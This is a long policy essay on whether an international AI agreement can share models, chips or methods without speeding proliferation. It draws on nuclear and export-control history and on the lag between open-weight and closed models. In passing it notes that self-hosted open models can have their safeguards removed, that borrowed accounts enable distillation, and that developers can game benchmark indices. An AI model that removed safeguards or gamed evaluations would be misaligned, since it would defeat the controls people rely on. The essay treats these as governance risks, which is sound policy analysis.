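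Miller studied only power reactors, regardless of who built them, using data for every country and year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for the rest. But countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After Miller controlled for this, their odds were only 1.4 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

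Weapons programmes are so rare that Miller could have missed a moderate effect, as he acknowledges. But nuclear power was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of his nine main models, which would be unlikely if it greatly increased that chance. Having a power programme also made little difference to whether countries that sought weapons got them. Among those that sought them after 1954, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

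### States that want bombs ask for help

These comparisons could all mislead because a government that has decided to build a bomb has a reason to look for foreign help. Recipients would therefore build more bombs than other countries even if the help were useless.

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, ten want a bomb. Eight of those ten get foreign help, and so do ten states with no interest in weapons. If the help makes no difference to the ten that want a bomb, and half of them succeed with or without it, four of the 18 recipients end up with bombs (22%), compared with one of the other 82 states (1.2%). Recipients then proliferate at 18 times the rate of other states, a bigger gap than Kroenig found, even though the help had no effect.

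Kroenig partly addresses this by comparing only the 18 states that already had a weapons programme. Among them, sensitive help still multiplied the yearly risk by about 4.4, with a 95% range from just over 1 to 17. When he matched recipients with non-recipients of similar wealth, industry and security, the estimate rose to about 13 times. However, matching can only balance measured factors, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wanted the bomb.

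Suppliers also choose whom to help. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that a supplier's strategic position best explains whether it gives sensitive nuclear help. Suppliers tend to help countries that share an enemy with them, and a country with a powerful enemy has more reason to want a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that suppliers of civilian nuclear technology also favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. But if help depends mostly on what suppliers want, it depends less on how hard recipients try to get it, which makes it somewhat fairer to compare countries that received help with those that didn't.

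France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started weapons programmes before they started building power reactors, so Miller measured whether a state that already had reactors began a weapons programme in the following year. He also did not control for anything that might be a route from reactors to weapons, such as foreign technical help, because doing so could hide the effect he was looking for. Argentina was the only country where a power reactor was running before a weapons programme began, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

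The evidence that help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design added to proliferation looks fairly good, although the eightfold figure should not be taken literally. The evidence is much weaker for help with ordinary reactors.

### Reactors made countries easier to watch and to punish

A reactor programme teaches people skills that are useful for building weapons, so it is a little surprising that such programmes did not lead to more weapons. Miller's explanation is political. A country with a civilian programme buys equipment abroad, employs well-known scientists and usually accepts inspections, which gives foreign intelligence agencies activity to monitor. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking the bomb, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 14.8% of the time when the country had power reactors and 51.5% of the time when it did not. The United States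 was also more than three times as likely in a given year to impose sanctions on the countries with reactors as on those without.

Those sanctions could hurt because most countries with nuclear power depend on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977, officials in Taiwan met to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme. Most thought Taiwan had to give in, because it would soon get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme around the same time, partly for similar reasons, though both governments also feared losing American military protection. Sweden set up its civilian programme partly to prepare for a bomb, but became too dependent on American technology to build one.

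This restraint had limits. India, Pakistan and South Africa used civilian programmes to justify plants that later produced material for bombs. Inspectors also missed some violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the IAEA confirmed the violations only afterwards.

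The restraint also took decades of effort. American officials expected reactors to spread weapons and worked to prevent it, so Miller calls the fear a partly self-defeating prophecy. As part of that effort, they shared reactors but withheld enrichment and reprocessing technology, even from close allies. The effort did not always succeed. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main supplier countries to stop selling this technology to states that did not already have it, but they could not agree (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

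Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban as evidence that sharing benefits can attract members to an AI agreement. The nuclear record supports this, though sharing worked best when suppliers could inspect what they had shared and stop supplying it.

### Could states have done it alone?

R. Scott Kemp's article "The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes" (2014) is the closest older version of the short-lag view. Kemp, a nuclear engineer, studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for bombs from the rest. He argues that even a country with fairly modest technical skills can build centrifuges without foreign help, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. Centrifuges need no reactor and give off almost no signs outsiders could detect. If he is right, controls on supply cannot explain why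 so few countries have the bomb. Most countries without it must not want it enough, and governments should work on those countries' motives.

This argument has considerable merit. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes at some point and never pursued weapons, including Japan, Finland, Ukraine and both Germanys. At least some of them could surely have built a bomb. The argument also implies that sharing reactors adds little risk, since a determined government could take a quieter route to a bomb.

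Iraq does not fit Kemp's argument well. Between 1981 and 1991 it tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods, and failed with all of them before settling on an electromagnetic method. Kroenig blames a lack of practical know-how that no blueprint contains. Centrifuge cylinders spin at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep them from crashing. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant worked. But by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon, and Miller notes that foreign governments knew little about its progress.

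It can also be hard to say what counts as developing a centrifuge "alone". Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the design at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. He needed little money and few staff, which fits Kemp's argument, but he already knew what worked. Pakistan's programme began with designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company. In both cases, know-how reached a new country without any government deciding to share it. This is also diffusion, but it would have been slower if Zippe and Khan had not moved.

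Another reply is that delaying a weapons programme can be worthwhile even if it could eventually succeed. Sanctions seldom forced a government to give up its programme, but they could slow it down. In the extra years, a new leader might take office or a neighbour might become less threatening. Kemp could accept this argument because it is partly about motives. But the delay has to be long enough for motives to change, and governments rarely change their minds in four months.

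### When withholding is pointless

American export law has long included a test for when diffusion makes a control useless. Section 5(f) of the Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Commerce Department to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a controlled item elsewhere. Under the department's regulations, which outlived the Act, the foreign item must be of comparable quality, actually available to the country concerned, and plentiful enough to make the American control ineffective. For an adversary, "enough" means that the country could already meet its military needs, so American exports would not add significantly to its strength.

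This is essentially a marginal-risk test with a legal deadline. If an item met the conditions, the department had to drop the licence requirement unless the president found that doing so would harm national security. In that case, the government had to try to persuade the foreign suppliers to impose controls, and amendments from 1985 gave it at most 18 months to do so.

In July 1989 the Commerce Department used the test to lift controls on selling ordinary office computers to the Soviet bloc. These machines were comparable to IBM's PC AT, which had launched almost five years earlier, and companies in Taiwan and elsewhere were making copies that anyone could buy. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected to the decision, but American manufacturers thought it was overdue.

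Formal decisions of this kind have been rare. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel complained that the US government used the test too little. In 2015, in a case that took less than a year, the department lifted a control on machines that etch patterns into silicon chips after a trade association showed that a Chinese company made comparable ones. In 2023 it imposed controls on more advanced etching machines as part of its effort to slow Chinese chipmaking.

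The US government loosened computer controls much further in the 1990s, without using the formal test. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get American computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. The government relied on a Stanford study's forecast of which computers would soon be too widespread to control. The study judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS already were, and that the figure would reach 7,000 by 1997.

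Within a year it emerged that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had bought computers from the American company Silicon Graphics. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling faster machines to such countries. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, criticised the Stanford study for offering too little evidence that sales of the machines could not be controlled. It also found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the foreign market, so much of what was available abroad was American. Manufacturers replied that buyers could link ordinary computers together to get similar performance. They largely won the argument, and by 2002 the civilian limit was 190,000 MTOPS.

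In November 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption products from the foreign availability rules, reasoning that exporting them could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. He added that officials could not debate foreign availability in public without revealing secrets. The FBI feared that strong encryption would protect criminals and terrorists, while software companies objected that they were losing sales with no benefit to security. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. In January 2000 the government allowed most commercial encryption to be exported after a single review.

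The change came partly from foreign products and partly from pressure by companies, civil-liberties groups and several lawsuits. The controls also created a lasting security problem. To comply with them, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into web software sold abroad, and much of that code was never removed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many websites, including American ones, use the weak encryption.

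The US government has come close to applying the foreign availability test to AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted all published weights, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The threshold would have risen whenever any developer, American or foreign, published the weights of a more powerful model. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

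Reviving the idea would raise the old argument about what counts as comparable. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranged from two to eight months depending on the test, so exporters and military officials could each cite a test that supported their position. An 18-month negotiation, which made some sense for office computers, would also be too slow for AI, because open-weight developers could catch up with a frontier model more than twice in that time.

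### From reactors to model weights

The nuclear cases took much longer. Even with foreign designs and technicians, the four recipients in the table needed six to 16 years to get a weapon, partly because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. The IAEA assumes that a basic bomb takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a country that receives a perfect design must still obtain one or the other. By contrast, a recipient of model weights needs only suitable chips, and can pass on a perfect copy the same day.

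Sharing nuclear technology could save a recipient years of work, whereas sharing a single AI model today saves months. Nuclear programmes were also slow enough that suppliers had time to notice what a recipient was doing and put pressure on it. The United States detected North Korea's reactor in 1982, about two years after construction began, and took two more years to realise that it was well suited to making plutonium, but still had time to act. With AI, the harm might already have happened by the time officials noticed that a member state had misused its shared copy of a model.

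Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. A service that runs a closed model is a bit like reactor fuel because the supplier can cut it off, as US controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. But a country that relied on such a service would be less dependent than Taiwan was on American uranium, because it could switch to an open-weight model if it lost access, while Taiwan had no free substitute.

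Kemp's advice to work on motives still applies well to governments, which can be offered trade or protection in exchange for restraint. It is little use against small criminal groups that nobody can identify, though such groups were never a serious problem with nuclear weapons.

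## Which forms of sharing add risk beyond what diffusion does?

Nuclear suppliers exported reactors for decades while trying to keep enrichment plants to themselves. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make a similar distinction between what to share and what to withhold. The risk added by sharing something depends on how long the recipient would otherwise wait for it, what harm the recipient might do with it in that time, and who else could get hold of it.

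### From money to model weights

Money is not itself a dangerous capability, but Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend it on anything, including chips and engineers. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used $78 million of computing to train GPT-4, and a forecast that a single training run might cost $1 billion by 2027. A grant of a few million dollars for clinics therefore could not pay for training a frontier model. It could pay to rent servers for a small hacking team, but most governments can already afford that.

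Finished applications are usually safe to share because they do only one job. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a sick cassava plant by pointing a phone at a leaf, using a model small enough to work without a signal, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how long another country would wait for such a tool, because somebody has to photograph the local crops and train the model, which may never happen without funding. However, some single-purpose tools are dangerous, such as programs that search software for flaws. In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of such tools and banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports.

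Supervised use of a closed model adds almost no risk if the recipient could already rent a server and run an equally capable open-weight model. The closed model may even be safer, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes.

Supervised use of a frontier model gives the recipient a head start of roughly two to ten months, depending on the skill. But the recipient gets less than the test scores suggest. When the British and American institutes compared American closed models with Kimi K3, they switched off safeguards that the public versions have, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. The owner can also filter answers, monitor use, slow the model down or cut a user off, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes in discussing how the United States might trade AI benefits for commitments.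 None of these controls is fully reliable, since outsiders could borrow a member's accounts and use them for distillation.

Sharing a copy of the weights is riskier than supervised use because the recipient can use the model without any of these controls. A single leak of the weights would also give the model to everyone able to run it. And a state could leave the agreement and keep its copy, a danger that O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, raises for both weights and chips. The lag before an open equivalent appears doesn't capture these differences, since the recipient would have waited just as long for one under either form of sharing.

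Unpublished training methods are most useful to developers with plenty of chips and good engineers, but those developers would probably work out many of the methods themselves. They also publish methods of their own. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and some of its software for running models across many chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The company says its new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing.

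Suppose that means the same result with 2.5 times less computing, and that efficiency normally rises tenfold a year. Giving the method to a developer that lacked it would then save

ln 2.5 / ln 10 ≈ 0.4 years,

or about five months. The developer could use the method in its later models too.

| What the treaty shares | Wait without sharing | What the recipient gets sooner | Who else may gain | Added risk |
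|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No typical wait | Whatever it buys | Sellers, corrupt officials | Low, unless it buys many chips |
| Finished applications | Often years | One service | Few others | Low for most tools |
| Supervised use of a matched model | Little or none | A dependable service | People with borrowed accounts | Close to zero |
| Supervised use of a frontier model | About 2 to 10 months | Limited use of new skills | The same people, and developers who distil | Low to moderate |
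| Frontier weights | The same, or longer if unreleased | A permanent copy | Anyone who obtains a copy | High |
| Computing power | Years, perhaps forever | Wide use of open models, and some training | Renters and smugglers | Depends on the amount |
| Unpublished training methods | Months for a strong developer | Better models from now on | Rivals who hire its engineers | High for a contender, low for most others |

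The ratings in the last column are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these risks.

### Why computing power is different

Anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, but a factory has to make every chip, and two countries can't use the same chip at once. A country that has little money or is subject to export controls may wait many years for a large supply. If the twelve recipients in the earlier example would have waited five years instead of four months, the simple sum would give 3.6 expected incidents instead of 0.24. The higher figure is surely an overestimate, since the chips would mostly serve clinics and schools. But a government can't defend a gift of chips by arguing that the recipient would have had them within months.

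Free models make chips more valuable. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot still planned to release the model's weights for free later that month. For a country that can download free models but lacks computing capacity, a few thousand chips may be worth more than permission to use another model.

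Suppose a treaty gives a country 2,000 H200 chips. At 20 chips per copy, it could run 100 copies of Kimi K3, each serving many people. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, as assumed earlier, the chips could do 10^24 in about two weeks, which would reach the cap in Miotti's draft treaty. They would need four years to do 10^26, a total the largest training runs have probably passed. This gift could help many hospitals or run a hundred automated hackers at once, but it would not create a frontier developer. A gift fifty times larger might, since it could do 10^26 calculations in a month.

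Chips are easier to control than weights in one respect, because a thief who steals a chip gets only that chip. Suppliers can also keep the chips and share time on them. Dennis and colleagues note that a cloud provider can adjust or withdraw such access, and could check whether customers are training risky models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering computing that can only run existing models, or chips with built-in limits on training. Dennis and colleagues think hardware controls still need a lot of research. Even a working limit on training would not stop a member from using an open model to attack computer networks.

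### A rule tied to open models

An agreement could avoid getting ahead of diffusion by sharing only what open-weight models already match. Let S(m) be the score of a closed model m on an agreed index, and O(t) the best score of any open-weight model available on date t. Members could use the closed model once

S(m) ≤ O(t).

The Biden administration's abandoned rule on exporting model weights used a similar moving threshold.

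For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, in Raschka's comparison. Members would therefore have gained supervised use of Fable 5.1, but not of the stronger Fable 5.2, on November 4, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. A member that could run K3.1 Pro itself would have gained no head start, so the added risk in the simple sum would be zero. More cautious negotiators could require another 90 days, which would delay access until February 2, 2027.

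The rule works only if the index is accurate, and developers can train models to score well on an index. They can also choose tests that favor their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. If a treaty's index were wrong by that much, members would get each closed model four months too early, and the twelve recipients would again add 0.24 expected incidents. A government that wanted a particular closed model could even encourage a domestic company to train an open one for the test. Secret questions would help, but the testers would have to keep replacing them.

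A general index can also miss a danger concentrated in one area. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training, and that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without this precaution. K3.1 Pro may therefore have been well behind Fable 5.1 in hacking. Under the rule, publishing this less dangerous open model would still have given members access to a possibly more dangerous closed one.

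Drafters could fix this by requiring a match in every dangerous area. The date would then depend on the area where open models were furthest behind. In biology, members would have to wait until somebody ran the tests. Even then, a small test may not show whether open models match. NIST warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks. On a pass-or-fail test of that size, a score of 32% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

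Open releases might also stop. Between July and September 2026, Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. If a later ban succeeded worldwide, O(t) would stop rising and members would receive no new models, but the rule would still not add to proliferation.

A rule that set a fixed delay in months would be more dangerous. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, so drafters might be tempted to let members use any model four months after its release. Members would then get Fable 5.1 on January 1, 2027, even if nobody had published a model as good. If open releases had ended, the treaty could become the main source of proliferation.

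Models with equal scores may also differ in abilities that nobody has tested. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models can look strong but sometimes handle unfamiliar work less well than closed ones. Clark has a commercial interest in this claim because Anthropic sells closed models, but private test results are consistent with it. If Clark is right, a closed model is more likely to have a dangerous skill that the index missed. An owner who discovers such a skill can restrict a supervised service but cannot recall weights, so the rule seems much safer for sharing access than for sharing copies.

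### Why the safest offers buy little

Even if the rule worked perfectly, members might not want what it offered, because a government has little reason to accept inspectors in return for something its citizens can download. A shorter head start reduces the added risk, but probably also the value to the recipient. With no head start, the clause adds no risk, but it is also nearly useless in bargaining.

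O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposal faces this problem. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The benefits would compensate members for accepting the restrictions. O'Keefe wants the benefits to be generous enough to attract states, yet "robust to their defection", and accepts that nobody yet knows how to design such a scheme.

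*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States compromise by offering models one to three generations behind its best. By December 2026 such an offer would have added little to what was already available. If each new version of Fable counts as a generation, K3.1 Pro had already matched the model one generation behind Fable 5.2, and Amazon's Ergo had matched the one before that. Older models would be more attractive if American companies kept their best systems secret, because a model one generation behind a secret one might still beat anything on sale.

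How much a treaty must offer a country depends on what that country would have to give up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Giving a country unmonitored use of the best models, or a real say in how the United States used them, would be power-sharing. China might refuse to stop its most advanced work in return for benefit-sharing alone, since the United States could later break the deal and keep the technology. This fits the bargaining models, in which a rival gives up the race only for something that would have helped it compete.

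Most countries have no frontier project to give up, so the dilemma is worst for the few countries whose restraint matters most. A treaty might ask Ethiopia to inspect large data centres and stop chips from being resold, and a fairly modest benefit could be enough in return. Governments show some sign of valuing this sort of arrangement. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But joining a partnership is much easier than admitting inspectors.

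### What is still worth offering when weights are free

Hospitals depend on reliable service far more than attackers do, so governments could promise dedicated computing capacity for running models, one of the benefits O'Keefe lists. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions shows why this capacity would be worth having even if the model were free. But it is still computing power, so the supplier would need to limit the amount and watch for misuse.

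Lower prices would probably persuade fewer governments. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A health ministry that handled ten million consultations a year, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would pay $90,000 a year for K3.1 Pro or $180,000 for Opus 5.5. Even free use of Opus 5.5 would therefore be unlikely to change a government's mind about inspections. A discount would be worth far more to laboratories and companies whose AI agents work for hours at a time.

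Technical help may be more persuasive, because free weights don't come with anyone to adapt them. O'Keefe suggests helping members tailor models to local needs. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, for example, has been building speech models for te reo Māori, which has no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Many governments would struggle to pay for such work themselves, and it adds very little to proliferation.

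Safeguards benefit everyone else more than the recipient. A supervised service can block attempts to build weapons, which protects people in other countries, but the recipient's own officials may mainly notice that it refuses questions and that a foreign company can read their documents. The leading states therefore have a reason to make the service attractive in other ways, perhaps by paying for it.

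Early access for defenders is the main exception to the rule against sharing capabilities before they would spread anyway. A treaty could give one vetted security team in each member country a frontier model before open models catch up in hacking. If each team were a tenth as likely to cause an incident as a recipient in the earlier example, twelve teams with a four-month head start would add 0.024 expected incidents. The head start would also give them time to fix security flaws in hospitals and power stations.

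This may be the best thing a treaty could offer, because the benefit depends on being early and the number of users stays small. It would still carry some risk, because some governments use the same people for defence and attack, and a model that can find flaws in the software of a country's own power stations can also find them in another country's.

### Access as leverage

A service that its owner can withdraw also gives the owner leverage. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries may come to depend on a shared model for public services and then face demands to change their policies. A leading state could also impose new export controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, and then offer to relax them as a "benefit". Members would then be making concessions for technology they would have had without the controls or the treaty.

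Several proposals rely on this kind of pressure. O'Keefe proposes threatening states that break the rules with expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The threat may be necessary, because a benefit that members keep whatever they do gives them no reason to comply. But it would be hard to stop the countries making the threat from also using it in a trade dispute.

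In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) think sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They compare it to foreign aid, which rival powers use to win influence, and argue that earlier promises of shared benefits have often disappointed poorer countries. In global health, for example, countries that provide genetic material for research usually do not get access to the resulting products. They suggest that countries with some bargaining power, such as India, whose huge market matters to American AI companies, should press for better terms.

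O'Keefe partly agrees and wants recipients to lead in deciding which benefits they need. The United States also has reason to listen because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests making promises more credible by moving in small, reversible steps, agreeing on penalties in advance, or having a third party hold something valuable in escrow until both sides have kept their word. It warns that these methods may fail if AI eventually makes one country so strong that it can break any promise with little consequence.

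A supplier's threat to withdraw a closed model is weaker if a ministry can run an open one instead, but the ministry needs computers that the same supplier cannot switch off. Chips in its own country would meet that need, but they are much harder for the supplier to monitor or take back.
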